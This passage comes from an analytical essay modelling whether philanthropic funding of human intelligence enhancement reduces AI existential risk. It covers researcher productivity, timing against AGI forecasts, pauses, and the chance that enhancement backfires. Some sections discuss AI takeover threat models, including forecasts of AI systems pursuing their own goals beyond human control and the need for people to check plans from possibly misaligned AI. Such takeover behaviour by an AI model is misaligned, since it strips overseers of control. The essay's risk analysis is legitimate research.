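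Research output is far more skewed than ability. Only 1.4% of the Finnish men invented anything, and a few inventors hold a large share of the patents and citations. Of the Olympiad contestants, who were all exceptional at school, 22% earned a mathematics PhD and 1% spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians. In the Pareto model of alignment researchers, a tenth of the people similarly do nine-tenths of the work, which makes each of them about 80 times as productive as the average of the rest. Crediting an enhanced researcher with that 80-fold difference would assume that it comes entirely from ability, but luck, hours, collaborators and choice of problem also contribute.

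Sceptics' best evidence comes from *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), which reviews data on more than 34,000 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates and chess players. It finds that nearly 90% of early and later stars are different people. Among the very best adults, those who peaked highest had done worse than their peers when young.

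The 90% figure is less damaging than it sounds. Their figures for athletes imply that they measure overlap by dividing the number of people in both groups by the number in either. For chess, 90% then means that about two of the world's ten best under-14s later reach the adult top ten, which is far better than an ordinary child's chances. For earnings, they report that the top 1% of children by cognitive ability and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people, but because the groups differ in size, the figure would be 80% even if every one of those children became a top earner. The negative relationship probably arises because people who reached the top from a weaker start must have had more of something else. They also note that below the elite, higher early performance generally predicts better results. Their evidence does show that early scores are a poor way to rank people at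 the very top, which is the range the advocates extrapolate to.

### The multiplier

A simple model of what one enhanced person adds to alignment, in units of one typical researcher today, is

M = q × s × b

where q is the person's output relative to a typical researcher's, s is the chance that they choose alignment, and b is the share of progress limited by insight, with compute, data and time limiting the rest.

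**Output.** Researchers are already more able than average, so a person with an IQ of 150 may be only about 20 points ahead of a typical researcher. The patent data suggest a q of about 4 for that gap. A pessimistic estimate could be 1.5, based on the citation data, where one SD of Olympiad points is associated with about 50% more citations. The Center for AI Safety's field-building model gives its strong scientist an ability multiplier of 10. The Pareto skew gives 80 if ability explains all of the skew.

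Advocates such as TsviBT would set q higher still. If typical researchers can't solve the open problems at all, no number of them equals one person who can, and q has no upper limit. The extra predictive power of the hardest Olympiad problems is weak evidence for that view. But SMPY's most able cohort represents the top 1 in 10,000, and no study has data on people seven SDs above the mean.

**Choice of field.** Critics ask how many of the world's smartest people work on existential risk. If the normal curve held worldwide, about 11 million people would have IQs above 145, and the roughly 3,000 people in AI safety would make up at most 0.03% of them. Nobody seems to have published an optimistic figure. The 22% of Olympiad contestants who took a mathematics PhD is a reasonable ceiling, since they were choosing a subject they already loved. The 1% used below is a guess, and it excludes people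 who join AI companies to build more capable systems.

The same arithmetic suggests that recruiting able people would be cheaper than enhancement. It implies that about 250,000 people alive today have IQs above 160, and a fellowship can recruit one of them this year. Enhancement has an advantage over recruitment only if it produces people at ability levels that hardly exist today, or so many able people that the supply of recruits is no longer a constraint.

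**Insight.** TsviBT's view of alignment implies a b close to 1. Kolota suspects that execution is scarcer than ideas, which implies a low b. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists bottlenecks in AI research that extra intelligence may not remove, such as the long wait to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model. Its examples concern AI research in general, and theoretical alignment work probably spends less time waiting for experiments.

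| | Sceptical | Working | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, relative output | 1.5 | 4 | 80 |
| s, share who choose alignment | 0.03% | 1% | 20% |
| b, share limited by insight | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| M, simple product | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 14 |
| M, if thinking and experiments alternate | 0.0003 | 0.016 | 1.8 |

The last row corrects a flaw in the product. Someone with no advantage (a q of 1) should count as one typical researcher, but the product gives b. If a project alternates between thinking and waiting for results, and greater ability speeds up only the thinking, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − b + b/q). With a b of 90%, even an infinitely able researcher finishes only ten times as fast. The correction barely changes the working value but divides the optimistic one by eight.

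On the working values, 50 to 60 enhanced people add as much as one typical alignment researcher. At TsviBT's guessed price of $100,000 a child, enhancing fifty people costs $5 million, compared with the $4 million assumed earlier for a research career, and that excludes the salaries of those who join the field. The choice of field is the least certain factor, with a range of nearly 700-fold, compared with about 50-fold for output and 9-fold for insight. Studying what very able people choose to work on would therefore improve the estimate more than another study of polygenic scores.

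### AI as a rival source of research labour

The multiplier assumes that a human researcher in the 2040s will be worth as much as one now, but AI systems already do a large share of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development with only broad human oversight, up from 1% in March. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday in November. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. A child conceived in 2030 would finish school twenty years after 2028.

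If AI labour can replace human labour at every task, enhancement adds very little to research output. In a laboratory with 100 researchers, a recruit ten times as productive as the others adds 10% to output. If the laboratory also runs 100,000 agents, each as good as a typical researcher, the same recruit adds 0.01%. A funder should then pay no more for the recruit than the price of the extra computing that would do the same work.

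The opposite happens if some tasks stay beyond the agents. Suppose AI takes over nine-tenths of a researcher's job. People who spend all their time on the remaining tenth can do up to ten times as much of it, and the quality of their judgement affects everything the agents do. A more capable researcher would then be worth more than today. Anthropic's 26% is compatible with either outcome, because it measures how much work AI does, not whether people will still be needed for the rest.

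Advocates of enhancement expect judgement about hard conceptual questions to stay scarce. They argue that AI speeds up coding and experiments, but that alignment is held up by other problems, such as working out what it would mean for a system far more capable than people to have the right aims. Evidence from 2026 weakens this argument by showing that judgement is no longer exclusive to humans, but it doesn't settle the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a comparison of research decisions in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. AI systems have also found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem. However, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

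Trust is a better reason to expect a lasting human role. If a company can't tell whether its AI system is aligned, it also can't trust that system's plan for aligning the next one, so people have to check the plan. AI agents already put in several workdays for each human workday, so there are too few people to check their work. But checking is often easier than discovery and may not require anyone with an IQ above 160.

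Enhanced people will reach working age in the 2040s, and they can contribute to alignment research only if AI has neither caused a catastrophe nor become reliably safe by then. That is more likely if AI progress has stalled or governments have stopped it, in which case AI labour might be closer to that of 2026 than to an extrapolation from it. The discount for AI labour should therefore be smaller than a forecast of AI progress alone would suggest. The general equation already accounts for the low probability of these worlds through the hazard rate, so lowering M for it as well would count it twice.

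A discount of one half is defensible if human judgement has an even chance of staying as valuable as it is now and would otherwise become almost worthless. This discount lowers the working multiplier to about 0.01, which is equivalent to one typical alignment researcher for every hundred enhanced people.

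## What delay does to the value of enhancement

Enhanced people may arrive too late to help with alignment. *The benefit of intervening sooner* (TsviBT, 2022) quantifies this delay with a small model. The model gives A in the general equation, which is the risk humanity would face during the years a grant gains.

### A race between two dates

Suppose strong enhancement becomes available s years from now, and the people it produces solve alignment T years after that. They succeed if no catastrophe happens in the first s + T years. If a grant brings the technology forward from year 15 to year 10, they also finish five years earlier.

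Starting five years sooner usually makes no difference. It matters only if a catastrophe would have fallen between the earlier and later finishing dates, so the benefit is the probability of that. If the catastrophe comes before the earlier date, enhancement is too late either way, and if none has happened by the later date, the later start would have been soon enough.

TsviBT begins with a deliberately implausible case in which the catastrophe has a 1% chance of falling in each of the next 100 years. Each year of acceleration is then worth about one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms, provided the work finishes within the century. The more realistic version makes these assumptions:

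- The hazard rate stays the same every year.
- For 20 years after the technology arrives, enhanced people contribute nothing because they are growing up.
- They then work through ten stages of research, one after another, which take two years each on average. The whole process therefore takes about 40 years.
- They are certain to succeed if they have enough time, and a catastrophe is certain to come eventually if they don't.
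- Their work has no effect on when the catastrophe would come.

Let q be one minus the yearly hazard, so that the chance of getting through n years safely is q^n. Let s1 be the earlier arrival date of the technology and s2 the later one. For any given T, the chance that the catastrophe falls between the two finishing dates is

q^(s1 + T) − q^(s2 + T) = q^T × (q^s1 − q^s2)

Since T is uncertain, the model needs the average of q^T. Humanity gets through the 20 years of childhood with probability q^20, which equals exp(−20L) if L = −ln(q). Each research stage is then a small race of its own. The stage ends at an average rate of one half per year and the catastrophe arrives at rate L, so the stage ends first with probability ½ / (½ + L), or 1 / (1 + 2L). All ten stages have to go this way, which gives

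gain = exp(−20L) × (1 + 2L)^(−10) × (q^s1 − q^s2)

At a hazard of 5% a year, L is 0.0513. The three factors are 0.36, 0.38 and 0.135, and their product is 0.018, or 18,000 microdooms. TsviBT got the same figure by numerical integration.

| Yearly hazard | Even chance of catastrophe within | Chance of finishing in time, with the technology in year 10 | Gain from having it in year 10 and not 15, in microdooms |
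|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 61% | 30,000 |
| 2% | 34 years | 37% | 35,000 |
| 3% | 23 years | 22% | 31,000 |
| 5% | 14 years | 8% | 18,000 |
| 10% | 7 years | 0.6% | 2,600 |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.003% | 21 |

### Why the gain falls so steeply

Doubling the hazard from 5% to 10% cuts the gain to a seventh. Almost all of the fall comes from the forty years after the technology arrives, since the last factor only changes from 0.135 to 0.143. The chance of getting through the childhood drops from 36% to 12%, and the chance of getting through the research drops from 38% to 15%. At a hazard of 20%, these chances are 1.2% and 2.5%. If the research always took exactly 20 years instead of sometimes finishing early, the gain at a 20% hazard would shrink from 21 microdooms to about 10.

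TsviBT's rule of thumb is that each year of acceleration cuts the risk by a third to a half of a percentage point. This fits a 5% hazard but is six to ten times too high for a 10% hazard.

The date when the technology arrives is also easily confused with the date when the world becomes safe. In an example from TsviBT's later writing, the hazard is 10% and making the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50 cuts the risk by about one percentage point. On the 2022 assumptions, safety in year 40 requires the technology to exist already. If the technology arrives in year 40 instead of year 50, the gain is only about 170 microdooms at a 10% hazard. At 5% it is about 7,000, close to TsviBT's central estimate of one percentage point (10,000 microdooms).

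The assumption that catastrophe is certain also needs correcting, because AGI might turn out well without enhanced people. If the arrival of AGI determines the outcome, the hazard in the table should be the yearly chance that AGI arrives, and the gain should be multiplied by the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. With Greenblatt's 45% risk of takeover at the present level of effort, the 18,000 microdooms in the 5% row become 8,200.

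### Constant hazards and peaked forecasts

A constant annual risk of catastrophe always leaves some chance that humanity survives into the distant future. At 10% a year, the median date of catastrophe falls in the seventh year, but humanity still has a 12% chance of reaching year 20 and a 1.5% chance of reaching year 40. If the forecast is instead a bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of three years, the chance of reaching year 20 is only about four in a million, which makes enhancement almost worthless.

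Few forecasters hold either view. Those who expect AGI soon usually do so because AI is improving quickly now. If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2036, something must have got in the way, such as a technical barrier, a shortage of computing power or a ban. The yearly chance of its arrival would then be lower than it is today.

Suppose, for example, that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it hasn't, a 3% chance in each later year. Having the technology in year 10 rather than year 15 is then worth 8,500 microdooms, before allowing for the chance that AGI turns out well. If the chance is instead constant at about 15% a year, the gain is only 270 microdooms. The value of enhancement therefore differs thirtyfold between two forecasts that both give AGI an 80% chance of arriving in the first decade.

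This is why TsviBT objects when funders turn down reprogenetics because they think AGI is coming too soon. Those funders might put the chance of AGI within twenty years at 90%, or at only 40%. If the yearly chance after that is 3% in both cases, enhancement is worth six times as much in the second. The objection is right about the arithmetic, so the useful questions for a forecaster are how likely AGI is to take longer than about thirty years and what the risk would be by then. Most published forecasts give a median, which is not enough to answer either question.

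### Evidence for and against short timelines

TsviBT accepts that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but thinks it a mistake to be more than about 80% confident that it will. TsviBT gives three reasons. Present systems need far more examples than people do to learn something, and they are poor at forming good new concepts. They improved quickly because developers trained them on vast amounts of human work, which let them copy human skills with little original reasoning. AI speeds up AI research mainly by writing code, while the most important research is held up by a lack of ideas. In a reply about the 2026 funding round, in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, TsviBT (2026) repeated that it makes no sense to be confident in short timelines, with or without a pause.

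Strong evidence on the other side appeared in autumn 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, saw some of the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from growing over the next year.

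That weakens the argument about coding, because METR measured how fast the models improve, not how fast engineers write code. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that to double overall progress, AI would have to make researchers perhaps four to nine times as fast, and about ten times as fast to keep up the new pace as the easy ideas run out. The speedup has to be larger than the doubling because better models also depend on more computing power, and finding better methods also takes experiments. Cotra's simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

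The estimate is still uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so TsviBT could still be right that AI does little for research whose results are hard to check.

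Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation, gives the most prominent warning. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he told a Toronto audience in November that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world and nobody can stop them. In an interview a week later (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), he put the risk for the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and said it would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

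| Who, and when in 2026 | Forecast | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, April–May | AGI, by a strict definition | median 2050 |
| AI Futures Project, November | An AI researcher better than the best human teams | probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI better than top experts at nearly everything | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | about one in three |
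| Christiano, November | AI takeover within a year | about 10% |

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, brought its forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), mainly because of METR's result. Less than three months earlier, even its fastest model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

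The panel's forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Lee (2026) explains the panel's definition in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts: AI must beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. A 2050 median corresponds to a constant chance of just under 3% a year, which matches the 3% row of the table. If Christiano's one-in-three chance applied every year, the same five years of acceleration would be worth about a hundredth of a microdoom.

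The panel deserves less weight than its size suggests. It answered before METR's report, and forecasters like those on it may have been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. AI systems also now produce work that copying does not seem to explain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his mind partly because systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

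On this evidence, an 80% chance of AGI within ten years is a reasonable estimate and may be too low. The case for enhancement only requires some probability of much later dates, which TsviBT's argument still supports.

### A working figure

The forecast of 80% within ten years and 3% a year afterwards gave 8,500 microdooms for five years of acceleration. That figure still has to be multiplied by the chance that late AGI ends in catastrophe. Greenblatt's 45% is probably too high here, because it assumes roughly the present effort over the present timescale. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, argues that the world is more likely to avoid a takeover on longer timelines, since institutions have more warning and the safety field has more time to grow. Greenblatt's 19% assumes a strong international agreement, which is too optimistic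 as a default.

These two risks give gains of 3,800 and 1,600 microdooms. A figure between them, 2,500, equals 500 microdooms per year of acceleration, or about 40 per month. The monthly figure drops to 10 if the chance of AGI within ten years is 95% instead of 80%. If a grant brings the technology forward from year 25 to year 20, the gain falls by about a quarter.

A smaller adjustment comes from Forethought, which estimates that a future without a takeover is worth 55–90% more if AI research is fully automated in 2035 rather than 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence by the later date. It also puts the value for 2035 at 30–50% above the value for 2027. A microdoom averted in the 2040s might therefore be worth up to a third less than one averted now. This reduction is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it lowers the value of enhancement, which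 helps only if timelines are long.

### Skipping the childhood

A method that worked on adults would avoid the 20-year wait for enhanced children to grow up. If it arrived at the same time as reprogenetics, the gain would be larger by a factor of 1/q^20, where q is one minus the annual hazard. This factor is 2.8 at a hazard of 5%, 8 at 10% and 87 at 20%. A funder who expects a constant 10% hazard should therefore prefer adult methods if they are more than about an eighth as likely as reprogenetics to work by a given date.

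TsviBT agrees with the logic and says that a Manhattan Project-scale effort to enhance adults would be worth leaving reprogenetics for. Without one, TsviBT expects adult methods to take decades anyway. Reprogenetics can copy nature because biobanks already show which genetic variants go with higher ability. The remaining problem is to build the right cell, and researchers can test most of that work quickly and partly in animals. Researchers on adult methods would first have to find out what to change. Each trial might take a year and cover only one volunteer, whose scores might have improved just from practising the tests. Animals are little help because nobody has a measure of animal intelligence that carries over to people.

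The post on the funding round raises doubts about two other adult methods. Returning adult neurons to a more childlike state might let them learn more easily, but it could also damage memories and cause mental illness. Copying a whole brain into a computer looks too dangerous to fund.

Assuming a constant hazard, though, exaggerates how much value reprogenetics loses while the children grow up. On the forecast of 80% within ten years and 3% afterwards, an adult method that arrives in year 10 is worth only 1.8 times as much as reprogenetics, because most of the danger has passed before either arrives. An adult method would have to arrive within the next few years to have a much larger advantage, and none seems close.

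A funder could also offer adult methods to people who already work on alignment, an advantage that the timing model leaves out. The working multiplier for enhanced children is based on 1% of them choosing the field, so for the same gain in ability, enhancing one alignment researcher could be worth about as much as enhancing a hundred children. This is a better reason to fund early research on adults than the 20 years saved.

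### A year sooner or a year's pause

TsviBT claims that if humanity has one long-term way out, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as making a pause in AI development last a year longer. This is exactly true in the timing model, where enhanced people succeed if they finish before the catastrophe, so finishing a year earlier has the same effect as delaying the catastrophe by a year.

The claim holds only if a pause stops all dangerous development while work on enhancement continues as before. A year-long pause that lets some dangerous development continue gains less than a year. A pause would also give ordinary alignment researchers an extra year, and it would help even if enhancement never works. Speeding up enhancement would do neither, so in practice a year of effective pause is worth more than getting enhancement a year sooner. Whether it is also cheaper depends on the price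 of policy grants.

The larger effect is that a pause changes the value of enhancement. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year, a complete pause starts now, and the hazard returns to 10% when the pause ends. The table shows the value of having the technology in year 10 rather than year 15.

| Length of the pause | Gain in microdooms |
|---|---|
| None | 2,600 |
| 10 years | 7,400 |
| 20 years | 21,000 |
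| 30 years | 61,000 |

The gain grows because each year of pause makes humanity more likely to survive until enhanced people finish. It shrinks again for very long pauses. Enhanced people would almost always finish within an 80-year pause, so a five-year delay would hardly matter.

Even an unlikely pause can account for most of enhancement's expected value. With a one-in-ten chance of a 30-year pause and no pause otherwise, the expected gain at a 10% hazard is about 8,400 microdooms, of which 6,100 come from the pause. A funder who thinks a long pause is impossible and AGI is imminent has little reason to support enhancement.

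Most proposed pauses are much shorter. Constantin reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. At a 10% annual hazard, a complete one-year pause would raise the value of enhancement by 11%. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and only something like that agreement could last long enough for children to grow up.

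TsviBT argues that a long pause needs to be paired with enhancement, because a pause without progress on the underlying problem only postpones the danger. That is reasonable if alignment is as hard as TsviBT believes. If ordinary researchers could solve it during a 20-year pause, the pause would be enough, and the work would be done before enhanced people could contribute. TsviBT also suggests that a credible plan for making people more capable would weaken the main argument for building AGI, that the world needs it to become rich and cure disease, but doesn't expect the effect to be large.

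### How much time a million dollars buys

The model estimates the value of getting strong enhancement a month sooner, but not the cost, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much sooner a given sum would bring it. This is the largest gap in the advocates' case. TsviBT admits in a 2022 post that some readers may find it implausible that anyone could speed up such a plan by five or ten years.

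The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round for human self-enhancement, worth $2–4 million, would be a good place to start collecting data. The fund accepted applications from charities and companies until 8 July, for technical research and for philosophical work on how people should use the results. It planned to announce recommendations by the end of November, but as of 5 December no list of awards appears to be public, so outsiders cannot yet compare the winning projects with the bottlenecks they are meant to remove.

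TsviBT is one of the people recommending grants in the round but does not have the final say. TsviBT's ideal application would describe a specific technology, give a detailed plan for reaching it, identify the main obstacles and propose a project that removes one. Suitable topics include the epigenetics of eggs and sperm, moving whole chromosomes between cells, and tiny devices for sorting cells. TsviBT has little interest in methods that could add a few points at most. These criteria are sensible, but they require only a plan. A funder could also ask each applicant to estimate when strong enhancement will arrive with and without the grant, and later compare the estimates with what happens. No one has such estimates now, so even rough ones would be an improvement.

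The sequencing of the human genome offers a rough comparison. The public project began in 1990 with a fifteen-year plan and finished in 2003, two years early, after a private rival, Celera, had entered with about $300 million. If Celera's entry accounts for the full two years, each million dollars saved about two and a half days. However, both teams already had working methods and needed only money and machines to scale them up, whereas strong reprogenetics still lacks a method for its hardest step. Most grants would save no time, though one that solved that step could save years.

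A simple formula helps to organise guesses. Let B be the amount, in millions of dollars a year, that already goes into the step everyone is waiting for, and let e be the percentage by which that work speeds up when spending rises by 1%. Then

months gained per $1 million = 12 × e / B

With e at one half, which is only an assumption, the results are:

| Already spent on the bottleneck each year | Gained per extra $1 million |
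|---|---|
| $3 million | 2 months |
| $30 million | 6 days |
| $300 million | about half a day |

Advocates think the true position is near the top row. TsviBT asks whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person in AI safety, the 300th in AI regulation or the 3rd in speeding up intelligence enhancement. But the last figure includes only people who pursue enhancement on purpose. Academic biologists and fertility companies spend much more on stem cells, eggs and sperm for other reasons, and some of that work will remove the same obstacles. The more this work overlaps with enhancement, the larger B is and the less time a donor's million buys.

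The formula also assumes that the grant speeds up the step causing the delay. A better polygenic score saves no time if the technology is held up by the epigenetic problem. Money can't shorten some steps, such as animal tests and human pregnancies. Progress in AI may also speed up the biology without philanthropic funding. The technology would then arrive sooner, but philanthropists could claim less of the credit.

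A million dollars of alignment grants averts 0.67 microdooms. If everything afterwards went right, each month by which enhancement arrived sooner would avert 40 microdooms, so a million dollars spent on enhancement would have to bring it forward by only half a day to match the grants. With the factors from the invented example (a 0.3 chance that the method works and people use it, a 0.1 chance that those people make the difference, and a net sign of 0.5), it would have to bring enhancement forward by a little over a month. Under the formula, a million dollars can do that only if less than about $5 million a year already goes into the bottleneck.

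## The chance that enhancement raises the risk

In TsviBT's timing model, enhanced people have no effect on when a catastrophe would come. But some of them would probably go into AI research, and if they brought AGI closer, they could raise the risk their funders wanted to lower. An estimate of enhancement therefore has to cover whether it raises or lowers the risk, as well as by how much. Getting the direction wrong is more serious than misstating the value of a grant through an error in the price or the delay, because it can lead a funder to pay for an increase in risk.

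The better humanity's chances are without enhancement, the more enhancement could reduce them. In the timing model, catastrophe is certain unless enhanced people succeed. With a 5% yearly hazard and the technology arriving in year 10, they have an 8% chance of finishing in time. If their presence doubled the hazard while they worked, that would fall to 3%, which is still better than no chance at all. So someone who thinks humanity is otherwise doomed has little reason to worry that enhancement would raise the risk, but for someone who accepts Greenblatt's 45% risk of an AI takeover, enhancement could reduce a 55% chance of a good outcome.

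### How it could make things worse

The fullest list of dangers comes from TsviBT, an advocate of enhancement. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) collects every plausible reason why human intelligence amplification (HIA) might increase the risk from AGI, including some that TsviBT doesn't believe.

One reason enhancement might raise the risk is that it would probably speed up exploratory AI research more than scaling. Large AI companies mostly scale up ideas that already work, which requires money, chips and electricity. Exploratory research looks for new ideas and requires little more than able people with ordinary computers, so it would probably benefit more from higher ability. It is also harder to regulate, because it doesn't need the large data centres that inspectors can find by their power use. TsviBT thinks scaled-up research is more likely to trigger AGI at any given moment, but exploratory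 research brings it closer in the long run, which is when enhanced people would be working.

AI companies would also compete for gifted recruits. They offer high pay and status, and they have kept attracting people despite years of public warnings. Children who grow up hearing those warnings may still take the jobs for the salaries. The prospect of enhanced people could also lead companies to work faster, either to stay ahead of them or to finish before they push for restrictions.

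Regulation might not keep up with AI research. To pass a law, people have to explain the danger, wait for legislators to absorb it and negotiate with opponents. Most of these people would already be alive and unenhanced, so enhancement would speed up lawmaking less than research. TsviBT suggests a soft threshold beyond which researchers can evade any rules regulators manage to enforce, as people evade tax and copyright laws. Countries might also quarrel over enhancement itself, leaving less attention for AI.

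Speeding up AI capabilities and alignment research equally may not help. If AGI is on course to arrive before anyone knows how to align it, doubling the speed of both produces the same outcome sooner. Alignment research may also gain less from extra ability than capabilities research, where researchers can test ideas on current systems and combine each new training method with many existing designs. Many alignment results show only that some approach can't work, and newcomers have to learn those results before they can identify promising approaches. Alignment research also takes patience, humility and judgement, which IQ tests measure poorly. TsviBT compares a rise in IQ alone to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

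A commenter under the essay thinks this last danger is already visible, since almost none of the estimated 11 million people with IQs above 145 work on AI risk. After another reader objected that the world's average IQ is below 100, the commenter gave revised counts ranging from 1 million to 7.5 million. Any of these counts supports the commenter's point that intelligence seems to do little for people's judgement about which problems matter. But the evidence comes from people with ordinary jobs and incentives, and it can't show what people far more able than anyone alive would notice.

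### How it could help

TsviBT's earlier essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), argues that enhancement lowers the risk. Its core intuition is that empowering people is good because it helps them get more of what they value, and TsviBT treats the other arguments as instances of this. One is that good outcomes are narrow targets. Building a safe AI takes much more understanding than building a dangerous one, just as healing a patient takes much more knowledge than cutting one open. People can also learn from failed attempts to build a powerful AI, but the first powerful AI that is unsafe may leave nobody to learn from it. If safety depends more on insight and foresight than building a powerful AI does, greater ability should help safety more.

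Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger of advanced AI, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. His *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) argues that safe ("friendly") AI requires a long series of insights, each building on the last, while many teams working in parallel can piece together an unsafe one. Faster growth would produce more geniuses for both, but work on unsafe AI would benefit more from them. *Differential intellectual progress* gives a simpler reason for the same worry, which is that unsafe AI requires only AI research, while safe AI also requires safety research.

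The two arguments are compatible if adding people has a different effect from making each person more able. More fairly clever researchers can work in parallel, which helps projects that can be assembled from separate parts. A few people of extraordinary ability might work faster through insights that must come one after another. TsviBT similarly argues that alignment gains most from extremely able people, whereas AI development also gains from many somewhat abler ones. If that is right, strong enhancement is more likely to reduce the risk than a gain of a few IQ points for everyone. According to TsviBT, Yudkowsky now favours enhancement, but as a way out once something else has delayed AGI.

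TsviBT also argues that enhancement would weaken the motive to build AGI. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases and making everyone richer, fewer people would accept a dangerous gamble for the same benefits. One critic replied that companies are building AGI because they think they can and expect it to be cheaper, more controllable and available sooner, not because they fear a shortage of clever humans. The critic is probably right about companies, whose profits depend on owning the AI, but voters might still be less willing to tolerate the gamble. TsviBT is quite uncertain whether society would give up AGI for this reason.

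More intelligent people might also recognise the danger sooner. Someone who understands exponential growth well becomes afraid early in an epidemic, and a sufficiently intelligent AI researcher might react to AGI the same way. If many people who were obviously more intelligent refused to build it, the remaining researchers would find it harder to dismiss the warnings. But the heads of AI companies who signed the statement on extinction risk are still trying to build AGI. Each may expect a rival to build it anyway, and understanding the danger better doesn't solve that problem.

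### Testing the reversal argument

TsviBT also gives a short argument that doesn't depend on these details. Making people less intelligent wouldn't lower the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest one. So making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk.

This applies a test from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006). Anyone who thinks that raising and lowering some quantity would both be bad should explain why the present level is better than those nearby. Without an explanation, we should suspect a bias towards the status quo, which is well documented. When researchers offered two groups of Californian electricity customers the same options, about 60% of each group chose the service they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's.

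Bostrom and Ord apply the test to the overall consequences of intelligence. It works well there, since few people would put lead back into paint to keep children from becoming more intelligent. But AI risk is only one of those consequences, and a change can be good overall and still raise AI risk.

The argument's first premise is also open to doubt. A commenter asked Yudkowsky whether worlds with slightly less intelligent politicians would have a better chance of safe AI. He said they would, if the change slowed growth or cut science funding without causing other bad decisions, though he worried that he was failing to imagine how much worse things could get. Someone can consistently think that a little less intelligence would be safer and a little more would be more dangerous. This view doesn't imply that the present level is best, so the test is not an argument against it.

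Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their reversal test is less decisive for larger changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain a point where the benefit peaks. Risk might fall as IQ rises by ten points, then climb when some people are far beyond what existing institutions can handle. Advocates want people seven standard deviations above the mean, so the test is weakest for the kind of enhancement they value most.

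A critic can also meet the burden by showing why the present level of intelligence might be special. TsviBT suggests that institutions have adapted to people as they are, and that rapid change could break their ability to control dangerous technology. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) argues more broadly that psychological and social variables depend on one another, so adjusting one at a time can destroy benefits that nobody has identified. Bostrom and Ord answer that there may also be unexpected benefits, and that greater intelligence could itself reduce other threats. The appeal to established patterns is also weak here because AI is already disrupting them, but it is still a reason to prefer gradual change to sudden change. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer situations than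 Bostrom and Ord recognise.

The argument is a good reply to people who simply find enhancement alarming, but it doesn't supply a probability.

### Turning the arguments into a number

A simple formula shows what the sign depends on. For each enhanced person,

net effect = s × a − c × h

where s is the share who go into AI safety, a is the risk each of them averts, c is the share who go into AI capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful), and h is the risk each of them adds. Enhancement lowers the risk if c/s is smaller than a/h. That second ratio is the break-even ratio.

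If the field has 3,000 people, one more safety career averts about 5.8 microdooms. An enhanced researcher does about 1.6 times as much as a typical one, so a, the number of microdooms an enhanced researcher averts in a safety career, is about 9.3.

The inputs for h are invented. Suppose 100,000 people work on capabilities, AGI is 20 years away when the enhanced researchers start, and a 1% increase in researchers speeds up progress by 0.5%. One extra researcher then brings AGI forward by 20 × 0.5 / 100,000 years, or a little under an hour. If a year's delay would cut the risk by one percentage point, that speedup adds 1 microdoom. An enhanced researcher who is 1.6 times as productive adds 1.6 microdooms.

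| | Positive case | Negative case |
|---|---|---|
| Share entering safety | 1% | 1% |
| Risk averted by each, in microdooms | 9.3 | 9.3 |
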